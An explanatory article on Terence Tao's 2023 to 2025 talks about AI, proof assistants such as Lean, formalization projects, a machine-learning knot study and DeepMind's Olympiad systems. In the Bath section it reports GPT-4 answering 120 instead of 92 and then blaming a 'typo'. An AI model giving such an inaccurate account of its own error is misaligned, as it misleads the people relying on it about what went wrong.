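# Terence Tao's public lectures on AI in science and mathematics, 2023 to 2025

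## What the lectures are and how they began, 2023 to January 2024

Between 2023 and 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao gave a series of talks on what AI and other machine tools can do for mathematics and science. Tao, an Australian who has long taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. At the age of ten, he won a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, and was the youngest person at that time to do so, according to Kevin Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, a book extract that Quanta Magazine published in June 2026.

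His view of AI draws attention partly because of that standing and partly because he tries the tools himself and reports failures as well as successes. He also served on President Biden's council of science advisers and co-chaired its working group on generative AI. He was still speaking about AI in July 2026, when he addressed the International Congress of Mathematicians. By then, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he was asking what the field's goals and values should be.

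Many of the talks share a single abstract, in which Tao says he will survey past and recent machine help in mathematics and speculate about its future. The abstract goes back at least to *Machine Assisted Proofs* (2023), a talk at the Berkeley institute SLMath. Tao used it again for the first of his *American Mathematical Society Colloquium Lectures* (2024), for an online colloquium of the Canadian-based institute PIMS (2024) and for his lecture to the Mathematical Association of America, *Machine Assisted Proofs* (2025). The Simons Foundation used a lightly edited version to announce *Machine-Assisted Proofs* in New York, and Caltech's *AIM Public Lecture Series* (2026) still used the original wording for a public lecture in October 2026. The abstract therefore doesn't show how the talks changed from year to year. Tao also appeared twice at events of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; DataFunTalk's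 *The Future of Mathematics with AI* dates the second to 3 December 2024.

| Date | Place | Audience | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2023 | SLMath, Berkeley | Anniversary symposium of the institute | Machine Assisted Proofs |
| 2023 (posted 9 October) | OpenAI Forum, online | OpenAI staff and guests | Exploring the Future of Math & AI |
| 3 January 2024 | Joint Mathematics Meetings, San Francisco | Mathematicians | Machine Assisted Proof |
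| July 2024 | IMO, Bath | Contestants | AI and machine assistance in mathematics |
| July 2024 | Science Museum, London | General public | The potential for AI in science and mathematics |
| 10 September 2024 | PIMS, online | Mathematicians | Machine-assisted proof |
| 3 December 2024 | OpenAI, online | OpenAI Forum | The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning |
| 2025 | Simons Foundation, New York | General public | Machine-Assisted Proofs |
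| 7 August 2025 | MathFest | Mathematical Association of America | Machine Assisted Proofs |

### The tools the talks are about

A proof assistant is software in which a mathematician writes an argument so that a computer can check every step. Tao explains in *Machine assisted proof* (2024) that each step of the proof corresponds to some lines of code, and that the code compiles only if the proof is valid. The proof assistant he uses and discusses most is Lean, whose users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of results proved in it. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Current Challenges and Barriers* (2023), the logician Jeremy Avigad likened Lean to a word processor for mathematics that finds mistakes as the user makes them.

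Formalization means rewriting an ordinary proof in the language of a proof assistant. It is slow because it requires writing out small steps that a human reader would fill in without noticing. Tao observes that the "obvious" parts of an argument often take longer to formalize than the important ones. Formalization gives very high confidence that a proof is correct, but not quite certainty. The proof assistant could have a bug (its developers keep the core small for this reason), or the formal definitions could differ subtly from what the mathematician meant, so that the computer has checked a proof of a different statement.

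Machine learning fits a program to example data so that it can predict new cases. The program is often a neural network, a function made of many simple operations with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to make the network's errors on the examples as small as possible. The network may be inaccurate on inputs unlike those examples, and it is hard to find out why it made a particular prediction. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a machine learning system trained on text. It produces an answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Likely text can be false, and fluent output with no basis in fact is usually called a "hallucination".

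### From a 2014 prediction to Lean

Tao's interest in machine checking began with the problem of how mathematicians work together. In November 2014, on a panel of five Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics winners, he predicted that hundreds of mathematicians might one day work on a single project and that computers might check the results instead of human referees. Authors would write in a language that software could translate into formal code, and would get an error message when the computer could not follow a step. According to Hartnett, the moderator and the other laureates found this less plausible than the idea that we live in a simulation, which another panellist had endorsed.

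The prediction drew on the Polymath Project, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers had started in 2009. Gowers posted an open problem online and invited anyone to contribute, and dozens of people produced a proof within months. Tao took part and later led some of the 15 projects that followed. But any contributor could introduce a mistake, so a moderator had to check everything by hand, which limited the size of the projects. Tao later told the OpenAI audience that the method also suited only a small fraction of problems, those that have some measure of overall progress and split into pieces that each need little expertise. A proof assistant takes over the moderator's checking but doesn't make more problems divisible in this way.

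In July 2022 Tao began organizing a workshop on computer assistance in mathematics, and one of his co-organizers, Kevin Buzzard, persuaded him to try Lean. Tao also felt that he could not keep promoting such tools without using them. On 9 October 2023 he announced that he would finally learn Lean, and he chose to formalize a ten-page proof of his own as an exercise. He had thought a week might be enough, but it took nearly a month. The hard parts were easy to formalize, but to prove that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, he had to search Mathlib for a suitable lemma (a small result used to prove a larger one), and his code kept failing because he had not specified whether a given 3 was a natural number, an integer or a real number.

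A week later, on 13 November, he invited volunteers to join a project he was leading to formalize a 33-page proof that he, Gowers and two colleagues had just posted. Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student, drew up a blueprint, which splits a long proof into small linked statements that different people can formalize separately. Tao broke the statements down until each needed about five lines of proof, compared with perhaps twenty for a lemma in a normal paper. About 20 people finished the formalization in three weeks, and by the end Tao was mostly finding tasks for others. He concluded that a mathematician could lead such a project without much skill at programming in Lean.

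Johan Commelin, the director of the Mathlib initiative, was not sure that the lesson would apply to other projects. He pointed out that Tao's project had attracted help because of its high profile, and that young mathematicians got little credit for such work when they applied for jobs. The first point is hard to answer from this one project, because Tao is one of the most famous mathematicians alive and the effect of his method can't be separated from the effect of his fame. Tao replied to the second that he would gladly mention contributions in letters of reference, though this helps only the people who worked with him.

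### The forecast and the panel of 2023

Tao made his best-known forecast before any of this work in Lean, in the essay *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, which appeared on 12 June 2023. He wrote it for an anthology, for which Microsoft had given him early access to GPT-4. He had found that GPT-4 could read the opening pages of a new paper and produce half a dozen questions that an expert might ask. Its mathematics was less useful. Tao could normally recognize a hopeless argument by its style, but GPT-4's nonsense had the right style, so he had to read it line by line to tell whether it contained anything of value. It often mentioned a concept that turned out to be relevant.

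Tao then predicted that by about 2026 AI would be "a trustworthy co-author" for mathematicians and for researchers in many other fields, provided that people used it properly and combined it with tools such as formal proof verifiers, internet search and symbolic mathematics packages. The date was approximate, and he did not specify what would make a co-author trustworthy. The condition about tools matters because he did not expect a language model to become reliable alone. In the comments under his blog post on the essay (2023), he called GPT-4's performance as a collaborator "only mildly promising" and wrote that unassisted error checking would not be feasible any time soon.

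The former Google computer scientist Christian Szegedy went further than Tao, predicting that computers would match or surpass human mathematicians at solving problems by 2026. Siobhan Roberts reported his prediction the following month in a New York Times article, *AI Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (2023). Tao had forecast that AI would be a colleague, without saying how much of the work it would do.

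On the day the essay appeared, the National Academies opened a three-day workshop on AI and mathematical reasoning that Tao had helped to plan. He mostly moderated, and his recorded remarks are largely questions. He asked whether machine learning had a guiding conjecture comparable to P = NP, the central open problem of computer science, and the two speakers replied that experiment drove the field instead. A few months later, an OpenAI guest asked Tao a similar question, and he gave a similar answer. When panellists at the workshop complained that formalization counted for little in mathematics departments, Tao saw a promising trend toward a broader definition of mathematics. When one of them argued that AI for pure mathematics carried less moral hazard than other uses, he recalled G. H. Hardy, who took pride in the harmlessness of number theory, which later became fundamental to cryptography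 and so to military work.

The fullest record of his thinking that year is the transcript of the OpenAI (2023) panel, where he spoke with three of the company's researchers, Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Selsam and Jakub Pachocki. GPT helped Tao most with secondary tasks such as writing code, formatting documents and organizing a bibliography, where he had little skill but enough to judge the result. He was programming more because of it. On research problems, he used it only at the start. He estimated that of eight suggestions, four or five would be obvious ideas he knew would fail, two would be rubbish, and one or two would be ideas he had missed. Picking out those last ones took prior expertise. In general, he thought such a tool extends a person's skills by about one level, so a beginner can do intermediate work, while an expert only gets some gaps filled.

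Tao compared GPT-4 to a nervous undergraduate at the blackboard, talking without stopping to think. It could get through a complex problem if someone corrected it at every step, but without correction its mistakes compounded. It also captured the form of mathematics better than the substance. Asked for the title and abstract of a talk on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, it described a talk that Tao would have attended, but the details were nonsense. Sutskever agreed that the model was unreliable but thought the comparison with a student misleading, because GPT-4 was much better than any undergraduate in breadth and in seeing connections, and much worse at simple calculation. He also expected more than Tao did from improved reliability, and thought things would change sharply once it crossed a threshold.

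Tao proposed using proof assistants to catch the models' mistakes. If a model must write its proof in a formal language, the proof assistant can reject whatever fails and send the errors back for another attempt. The model could in turn write the formal language for mathematicians, most of whom find it very hard. A few weeks into learning one such language, Tao had needed an hour to prove something on the level of one equals one. Mathematicians still prove each theorem by hand, but Tao expected that with these tools combined, a mathematician would solve one problem in full and the AI would solve the other 999 of the same type.

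Such limits become outdated quickly. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), by March 2026 Tao had moved from cautious experiments with AI to regular use over about a year.

The moderator, Mark Chen, finished by asking about alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI do what people intend. Tao answered that society almost never automates anything completely, because of the risks. It partly automates driving, aviation and financial trading, and keeps people involved. He expected fully automated AI to fail in such visible and "hilariously bad ways" that people would hold back, and he thought partial automation could deliver a substantial share of the benefits over the next few decades. He said that people can't solve alignment, "but maybe we don't have to", since AI could become far more useful without a solution. OpenAI (2024) later summarized this as a case for human oversight, which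 is fair, but the argument depends on his prediction that people will hold back. Tao did not discuss what would happen if competition pushed companies past the point where he would stop, or if the failures were not visible.

His answer fits a ranking of near- and medium-term AI risks he had posted on his blog in June 2023. He ranked malicious humans with AI assistance first and malfunctioning autonomous AI last, well below people misusing AI by mistake. When an audience member at the panel asked about Tao working on alignment himself, he said it was not his comparative advantage. He added that the question was not yet mathematically well defined and might need people from the humanities.

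### The American Mathematical Society lecture, January 2024

By the time Tao spoke in San Francisco on 3 January 2024, he had finished the Lean project and developed his scattered remarks of 2023 into an argument. He wrote it up as *Machine assisted proof*, which the American Mathematical Society published in its *Notices* in January 2025. The mathematician Michael Harris criticized the article in *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*.

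Tao begins by presenting AI as the latest in a long line of mathematical aids. For centuries, mathematicians have used human calculators, and later machines, to compile tables in which they could spot patterns, to solve equations numerically and, more recently, to search through large sets of logical possibilities. This picture is calmer than the one in his June 2023 essay, where he wrote that people would have to recalibrate their expectations of software or abandon them entirely. Both views have some merit, but the history only partly covers the new tools because AI, unlike a table of logarithms, can produce convincing arguments for false statements.

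Tao singled out three newer tools, machine learning, proof assistants and large language models, and found none of them ready for general use by mathematicians. Machine learning can reveal unsuspected relationships but doesn't prove or explain them, and it needs a lot of data in a standard format, which many areas of mathematics lack. Large language models are easy to use but unreliable. Proof assistants are reliable, but Tao estimated that writing a correct formal proof was about 20 times as difficult as writing a correct informal one. This ratio, called the de Bruijn factor, was falling, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to its dropping below one. Formal proofs would then take less work than informal ones, which he thought would transform the field.

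He is most interested in combining the tools so that one makes up for the weakness of another. A language model drafts short formal proofs, and the proof assistant filters out the bad ones. Small routine statements often hold up formalization, so even a model that could prove only those would speed up the whole process. The additional formal proofs would also provide more data for training the next models.

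Easier formalization would also change how mathematicians collaborate. Traditional collaborations rarely have more than about five authors, partly because each has to trust and verify the others' work. If a proof assistant does the verification, strangers can contribute, and some can manage the blueprint while others handle single pieces without understanding the whole. This is the Polymath idea without the bottleneck of checking contributions by hand. Tao also imagined researchers studying hundreds of equations at once, where a paper now treats one or two. They would work out one case and have AI adapt the argument to the rest.

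The filter tests for little besides correctness, and a proof assistant cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Tao had told the OpenAI audience that nobody had a data set of interesting and uninteresting mathematics from which a model might learn the difference. This is one reason that in the lecture he left the high-level ideas to people. For the near future, he expected an assistant that could suggest ideas, catch errors, and do routine checks and literature searches. He dismissed the idea of a superintelligent AI solving complex problems autonomously as science fiction. He did not say which combination of tools would work best. Some early demonstrations needed enormous computing power, often on company-owned models, and others needed so much expert supervision that they could not yet be scaled up.

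## The talk to Olympiad contestants in Bath, July 2024

Six months after the San Francisco lecture, Tao presented much of the same material to contestants at the 65th IMO in Bath. He probably spoke on 20 July. He mentioned that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had presented its geometry program AlphaGeometry earlier that day, and Rute relayed news of that session while it was under way on 20 July, in van Doorn and Rute's online discussion *AIMO at IMO 2024* (2024).

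Tao warned the contestants that research is unlike a competition. A researcher spends months on a problem instead of hours, and sometimes has to change the problem after failing to solve it. He gave many of his figures from memory, and several differ from those in the original papers or in his own article *Machine assisted proof*, dated 8 June.

### Human computers and a 200-terabyte proof

Tao began, as in San Francisco, with the history of machine assistance in mathematics. The Romans calculated with the abacus, and for centuries a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate. During the Second World War, young women with adding machines did ballistics calculations, and Tao said computing power was measured in kilogirl-hours, each equal to the work of a thousand women in one hour.

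Tao's first example of a pattern found in tables was the work of Legendre and Gauss, who guessed from lists of primes roughly how many primes lie below a large number, long before anyone could prove it. Tao uses the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists hundreds of thousands of sequences. A mathematician works out the first five or ten terms of a sequence that has come up in a problem and looks them up. If someone has already entered the same sequence from an unrelated problem, the two problems may be connected.

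Tao then moved from tables to SAT solvers, which are programs for solving very large logic puzzles. A SAT solver is given a list of true-or-false statements with constraints between them, and works out whether any combination of true and false satisfies every constraint. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of statements, and Tao put the practical limit at about a thousand statements.

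His example went well past that limit. It concerned whether every colouring of the whole numbers in red and blue must contain a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with a² + b² = c², all of one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that it must in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. They showed that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured without such a triple, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. A computer can check a good colouring for 7,824 in a second. Proving the result for 7,825 requires ruling out 2 to the power 7,825 colourings, far too many to try one by one.

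Heule and his colleagues gave the solver one true-or-false variable for each number and one constraint for each triple, requiring that its three variables not all have the same value. Discarding the constraints that could not affect the answer left 3,745 variables. They divided the problem into a million cases and ran these on 800 processors for about two days, a little over four years of work for a single processor. They compressed the proof from almost 200 terabytes to 68 gigabytes. Tao gives the compressed size correctly in his article, but in Bath he said 86 gigabytes.

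Tao doubted that a human could ever solve this problem unaided. The computer proof doesn't help anyone understand the result, and Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. But the proof is very reliable. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second check of all million cases by a formally verified program, which took about seven years of processor time. After that check, the only thing left to trust was that the logic puzzle correctly expressed the original question.

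### Why formalization became worth the trouble

Other early computer proofs were harder to trust because people had done part of the checking. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their proof used a list of 1,834 small configurations. A program checked that each one could be replaced by something simpler, and Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, checked by hand that every map had to contain at least one of them. She worked through hundreds of pages of microfiche, which turned out to contain several errors, all fixable. In Bath, Tao mixed up which check was done by hand and which by computer. Nearly thirty years passed before anyone verified the theorem in a proof assistant.

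The Kepler conjecture gave mathematicians a stronger reason to formalize. It states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges, which fills about 74%. In the 1950s László Fejes Tóth suggested dividing space into cells, one around each ball, and proving inequalities between neighbouring cells to show that a gain in density in one place forces a loss nearby. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson got a version of this approach to work in 1998. They gave each cell an adjustable score in place of its volume and changed the score whenever they got stuck. This saved them months but meant redoing earlier steps. Tao said the proof came to 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

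According to Tao, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and became 99% certain of it, but could not certify the computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the referees became exhausted and quit, and that full publication came nearly eight years after submission. Out of frustration, Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalize the proof. He announced it in January 2003 and finished in 2014 with 21 collaborators, after about 20 work-years. The project therefore took eleven years, as Tao writes in his article, rather than the twelve he gave in Bath.

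Tao told the contestants that mathematicians now have complete confidence in the result. This is fair for the theorem but not for the original proof, which the referees struggled with. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) formalized a heavily rewritten version, correcting hundreds of small errors as they worked, and state that they cannot vouch for the original.

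Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, wanted a formal proof of one of his theorems because he doubted his own proof. He had founded condensed mathematics, which aims to apply algebra to the study of spaces of functions, and its usefulness there depended on the theorem. He had spent a year on the proof, and as far as he knew nobody had dared to check the details. In Coconote's transcript of the talk, *AI's Role in Transforming Mathematics*, Tao reads out Scholze's remark that being 99.9% sure was not enough. The written proof was only ten pages long, but it relied on so much advanced material missing from Mathlib that a group of volunteers needed 18 months to formalize it in Lean. The proof was basically correct, though they found minor problems and some simplifications. Tao thought the by-products mattered more, because the volunteers had greatly extended Mathlib and developed the blueprint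 software that he used for his own theorem.

About 20 people had formalized that theorem, known as PFR, in three weeks in late 2023. Formalization had taken eleven years for Hales's proof and 18 months for Scholze's, but the tools had improved less than those times suggest. The PFR proof was largely self-contained, whereas Scholze's needed a library that did not yet exist and Hales's included enormous calculations.

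### PFR as the worked example

PFR is about sets of binary strings, added digit by digit without carrying. Suppose adding the members of a set A in pairs produces at most K times as many strings as A contains. Then, by the theorem, at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A cover A. A subspace here is a set that contains the sum of any two of its members. A set that grows little under addition must therefore have a lot of structure.

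Tao showed the contestants the project's blueprint as a graph. Each bubble was a statement, linked to the statements it depended on, with PFR at the bottom. A green bubble meant someone had proved the statement in Lean. A blue one meant the definitions were in place and anyone could start on the proof, and a white one meant nobody had yet written the statement in Lean. Volunteers picked a blue bubble they thought they could manage. Some were specialists in probability, and others were programmers who were not professional mathematicians but were good at small puzzles. Tao could accept contributions from people he had never met because the project accepted only code that compiled.

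Tao estimated that formalizing a proof takes perhaps ten times as long as writing it by hand. His article, dated six weeks earlier, gives a factor of about 20. Both figures are guesses from experience, so the difference is not evidence that formalization had become twice as fast.

After the project, an improved argument reduced the 12 in the theorem to 11. Revising an ordinary paper would have meant going back through the whole proof to see what the change affected. In Lean, the team changed the number, found that the code now failed in about five places, and repaired those within a few days. Tao concluded that the formal method was already faster for some kinds of work, though only once someone has formalized the first version.

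### The knot study, step by step

Tao's example of machine learning was a 2021 study of knots. A knot is a closed loop of string, and two knots are the same if one can be deformed into the other without the string passing through itself. To tell knots apart, mathematicians calculate invariants, which are quantities that stay the same under any such deformation. One of these, the signature, is a whole number calculated from the pattern of crossings in a flat drawing of the knot. Others, the hyperbolic invariants, measure the geometry of the space around the knot. Before the study, nobody knew of a link between the signature and this geometry.

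Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a relationship between a knot's signature and its geometric measurements in data on about 2.7 million knots. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the measurements. Tao said the network was right about 90% of the time. The published accuracy is 78%, compared with 25% for a baseline guess, which is still strong evidence of a relationship. Tao also said the network had about 20 inputs, and his article says about two dozen, but *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) reports a dozen.

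The network could predict the signature but did not show how it depended on the inputs, so the team measured how strongly the network's error responded to a small change in each input, a method called saliency analysis. Three inputs stood out, the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, which together describe the surface of a tube around the knot. A second network that received only these three did as well as the first. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this "undoubtedly decisive evidence" that the three inputs hold nearly all the information about the signature, but the team soon found that this was true only for knots like those in the data.

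The mathematicians then plotted the three quantities against the signature and combined them into a new one, the natural slope, equal to the real part of λ/μ. To picture it, start from a loop around the string and set off at right angles to it, along the surface of the tube. By the time the path meets the loop again, it has gone once along the knot minus some number of turns around it, and that number is the slope. It came out close to twice the signature. The team conjectured that the gap between the two was never more than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant:

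|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K and vol(K) is the volume of the space around it. The conjecture agreed with several large data sets, but it was wrong. Tao recalled that the team had used the neural network to refute it. In fact they built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids for the purpose and found counterexamples among them. The corrected version, which they proved, is

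|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

where inj(K), the injectivity radius, is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, also proved that the injectivity radius cannot simply be left out, by repeatedly twisting three strands of a knot. Tao told the contestants that the volume had turned out to be almost irrelevant. That is true of the network's predictions, but the volume is part of the theorem, where it limits how far the signature can stray from half the slope.

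The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that the study overstated the role of AI. The network had shown that a relationship existed and picked out three inputs, and the mathematicians and other software had done everything else. Davis thought ordinary statistics would probably have been enough with so few inputs and so many examples. A simple linear model that uses only the slope also reaches 78%, which supports his view. But the slope was not among the original inputs, and the mathematicians invented it only after the network had identified the three inputs. Davis did not try an ordinary method on the original measurements, so his review does not show whether one would have found the same three. His criticism applies more to the headlines than to Tao, who said that machine learning gives hints about where the connections are and that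 people still have to make them.

### Language models in Bath

Tao gave an example in which the language model GPT-4 had produced a complete, correct solution to a slightly simplified problem from the 2022 IMO. He called the example extremely cherry-picked and said that the success rate on hundreds of problems of that level was about 1%. He gave no source for the figure, and it doesn't appear in his article.

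The same model had answered 120 when asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, then worked through the calculation step by step and reached the correct answer, 92. When asked about the discrepancy, it gave a typo as the explanation. Tao attributed the mistake to next-word prediction. He concluded that AI can do well on tasks people find hard and fail at ones they find easy, so a person's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what it can do.

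Tao had also found GPT useful for talking through problems. When he was stuck on a problem in combinatorics, he asked it for other techniques and received about ten suggestions. He had already tried or could dismiss around five of them. One that he had overlooked was generating functions, which turn a sequence of numbers into the coefficients of a single algebraic expression. He saw at once that this was the right approach.

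For formal proofs, he used GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next line of code as the user types. About 20% of its suggestions were close to correct, which was enough to save time because someone who knows Lean can quickly judge a line and the compiler rejects a bad one. A large formal proof has tens of thousands of lines, but Copilot could complete proofs of only one or two. Experimental systems that sent the compiler's error messages back to the model were reaching four or five.

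### The forecasts and the questions

Tao thought computers were still a long way from solving mathematical problems directly, which some people hoped would happen within a few years. He said specialized systems could handle narrow classes of problem, though not with full reliability, and "for the next few years at least" AI would basically be a really useful assistant. A second transcript, Coconote's *AI in Mathematics Evolution*, has the same wording. The forecast was looser than his 2023 prediction of a trustworthy co-author by about 2026, since it had no end date and no standard for the assistant to meet.

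Tao was more excited about two things that AI could not yet do. He hoped that it would become good at making conjectures by finding connections in enormous data sets, as in the knot study but automatically. Nobody knew how to do this, he said, partly because the data sets did not exist. He also returned to his idea of studying many problems at once, and imagined giving an AI 1,000 similar problems and a single technique. If the technique solved, say, 35% of them, the mathematician could then try another technique or a combination. It now takes dozens of papers over decades to learn what a method can and cannot do. Tao expected mathematicians to keep proving theorems in the old way too, because otherwise they could not guide the AI.

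Tao had time for three questions, and only the first was about the talk. A listener asked about Vladimir Voevodsky, who had worried that proofs in his field were too abstract for anyone to check and had proposed new foundations for mathematics. Tao replied that some proof assistants use those foundations but that Lean, by design, does not. He hoped that several systems would coexist and that AI would learn to translate proofs between them. The second questioner asked about going to university very young. Tao, who had started at 13, said that it was not a race and that it had worked for him because he could live at home. The third asked how he chose problems, which he does mostly through conversations with other mathematicians, and what his Erdős number was. It is two, meaning that he is two steps of co-authorship away from the mathematician Paul Erdős.

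The next speaker, from the trading firm XTX Markets, presented the firm's AIMO Prize for AI that can solve Olympiad problems. Tao had endorsed the prize as a way to compare different approaches. XTX also supported that year's IMO, according to the recording's description in Video Highlight's *Terence Tao at IMO 2024*. Frieder (2025) recounts in *AIMO Remarks* that by the following year the AIMO contest was one of the largest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions.

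### DeepMind's silver medal

On 25 July, probably five days after the talk, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that two of the company's systems had solved four of the six problems from the same Olympiad. They scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The four included the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Gowers and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions by the official rules.

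The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days per problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. According to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024), Gowers wrote that the contestants would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time. He also expected the systems to get faster. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

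In Bath, Tao said that AI was still nowhere near solving a large majority of Olympiad problems. Within the week, AI systems had solved four out of six. That is arguably not a large majority, but it made "nowhere near" out of date, and a year later Google DeepMind (2025) reached the gold-medal standard. The systems' design supported his argument better than their results did. AlphaProof, which solved three of the four problems, combined a language model with Lean, as Tao had recommended. The model proposed steps, Lean checked them, and each verified proof was used to train the model for harder problems. This approach had advanced from proofs of a few lines to Olympiad solutions much sooner than his talk suggested.

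Tao's main forecast was about research. An Olympiad doesn't test research, because its problems are known to have solutions that a student can find in a few hours. Gowers, who had been in the audience in Bath, was less sure than Tao that the assistant stage would last. He thought mathematicians might be close to having a program that could answer a wide range of their questions, but wrote that it was "hard to say" whether they were also close to being redundant.

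## The London lecture on AI in science, July 2024, and its reception

A few days before his talk in Bath, Tao gave a public lecture in London on when to rely on AI, in mathematics or outside it. The lecture, held at the Science Museum on the evening of 17 July 2024, sold out in advance, according to Oxford Mathematics' *The Potential for AI in Science and Mathematics* (2024). Tao spoke for about 25 minutes, then took questions from Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University and former coach of the United States IMO team. Oxford's mathematics department, which organized the event, broadcast it on YouTube on 7 August. XTX Markets, the firm behind the AIMO Prize, sponsors Oxford's public lectures.

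Andrew Wiles, Roger Penrose and Gowers all presented their latest work in earlier lectures in the series, according to Oxford Mathematics' *Public Lectures*. Tao instead spoke about AI, which he knew as an experienced user rather than a specialist.

### Convincing errors and the jet engine

Tao begins by arguing that developers train a language model to produce output that resembles good answers, so its wrong answers resemble good answers too. People usually judge work they can't check in full by signs such as clumsy wording, misused terms or a missing step. These signs help with human work because people usually struggle to write fluently about a subject they don't understand. A language model writes fluently even when it is wrong, as when GPT-4 gave 120 instead of 92 as the answer to 7 × 4 + 8 × 8.

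Tao gave medical, financial and therapeutic uses as examples of where AI is not yet safe, because a convincing mistake could do serious harm and the person relying on the AI can't detect it. A patient can't tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one by how well it reads. He compared AI to a jet engine, a powerful invention that can't safely carry passengers until it is part of an airliner. An airliner also needs an airframe, controls, testing and rules, which take far longer to develop than a first working engine.

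The comparison explains why an impressive demonstration is little evidence of safety, but it is too reassuring. The public could not fly on a bare jet engine, whereas in 2024 anyone could already ask a chatbot about a symptom or an investment. The comparison also implies that the remaining work is ordinary engineering. Engineers can learn a jet engine's limits by running it until it fails. It is much harder to list the questions on which a language model will fail, partly because, as Tao told the contestants in Bath, human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide.

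Tao considered some uses of AI acceptable already because a mistake would do almost no harm. His example was the backgrounds of his own slides, which AI had generated. An odd detail in one of them would not affect what the audience learned from the talk.

The risk in all these cases depends on how likely an error is to get through and how much harm it would then do. The slide backgrounds are safe because a wrong picture does very little harm, however often the AI produces one. Tao then turned to science, where errors can do a lot of harm but researchers have ways to stop them from getting through.

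### The fire hose and the filter

Tao compared AI to a fire hose that produces a huge amount of undrinkable water, which is useless to a thirsty person but valuable to someone with a filter. Scientists have such a filter because they normally test a claim before accepting it, by running an experiment, repeating a measurement or checking a proof.

His main example was drug design. A very large number of molecules might act on a given disease, and synthesizing and testing each one is expensive, especially in clinical trials. An AI system can predict which molecules are most likely to work, so that chemists make and test only those. The idea was already familiar in Oxford, where Charlotte Deane had lectured that spring on the "power and pitfalls" of machine learning in designing molecules. The university's notice for her talk, *Oxford Schmidt AI in Science Annual Lecture 2024* (2024), listed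 better drug candidates among AI's contributions to science.

An unreliable system can still be valuable in drug discovery. In a hypothetical case where one candidate in 1,000 works, chemists who picked at random would have to make about 1,000 molecules for each success. If AI drew up a shortlist on which one in 50 works, they would need to make only about 50. The AI would still be wrong about 98% of the molecules it recommended, which would be disastrous in a doctor, but it would cut the cost of synthesis per success by a factor of 20. Nobody takes a molecule until it has been tested, so most of the AI's mistakes waste money without hurting patients.

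Unlike the fire hose, which only supplies water, an AI that narrows a list of candidate drugs also discards some of them. Chemists can discover its mistakes only among the molecules they make and test. An AI trained on known drugs may reject a molecule that works in an unfamiliar way, and later trials can't recover it. Researchers could limit this problem by also testing a random sample of rejected candidates, at some expense.

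### How good the filter is

Mathematics has the best filter for incorrect AI output. In an interview published that June, *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'* (Drösser, 2024), Tao said that once the volunteers had formalized PFR, Lean needed only about half an hour to check the whole project. A proof assistant also accepts almost no false proofs, so it doesn't matter much how many bad ones an AI submits.

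Checking a proof in Lean takes little effort, but someone first has to write the proof in Lean. Tao told Scientific American that formalizing another of his projects would take a month of his time, and that it was often smarter to wait until the tools improved. In March 2026, OpenAI reported his view that most working mathematics was still informal, written in ordinary prose. Human readers therefore still had to check most mathematics, and a convincing error can fool them.

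Experimental tests are slower, and they also give some wrong results. Suppose a laboratory test passes 95% of the molecules that work and 5% of those that don't. Of 1,000 molecules on the AI shortlist above, 20 work and 980 don't, so the test passes 19 good ones and 49 bad ones. Without the shortlist, it would pass about one good molecule and 50 bad ones per 1,000. AI makes the test more useful if it improves the quality of the candidates. If it only adds more candidates of the same poor quality, the test passes the same proportion of bad ones, leaving more for later, more expensive trials to screen out. Those trials can't go much faster, because some side effects take months or years to appear.

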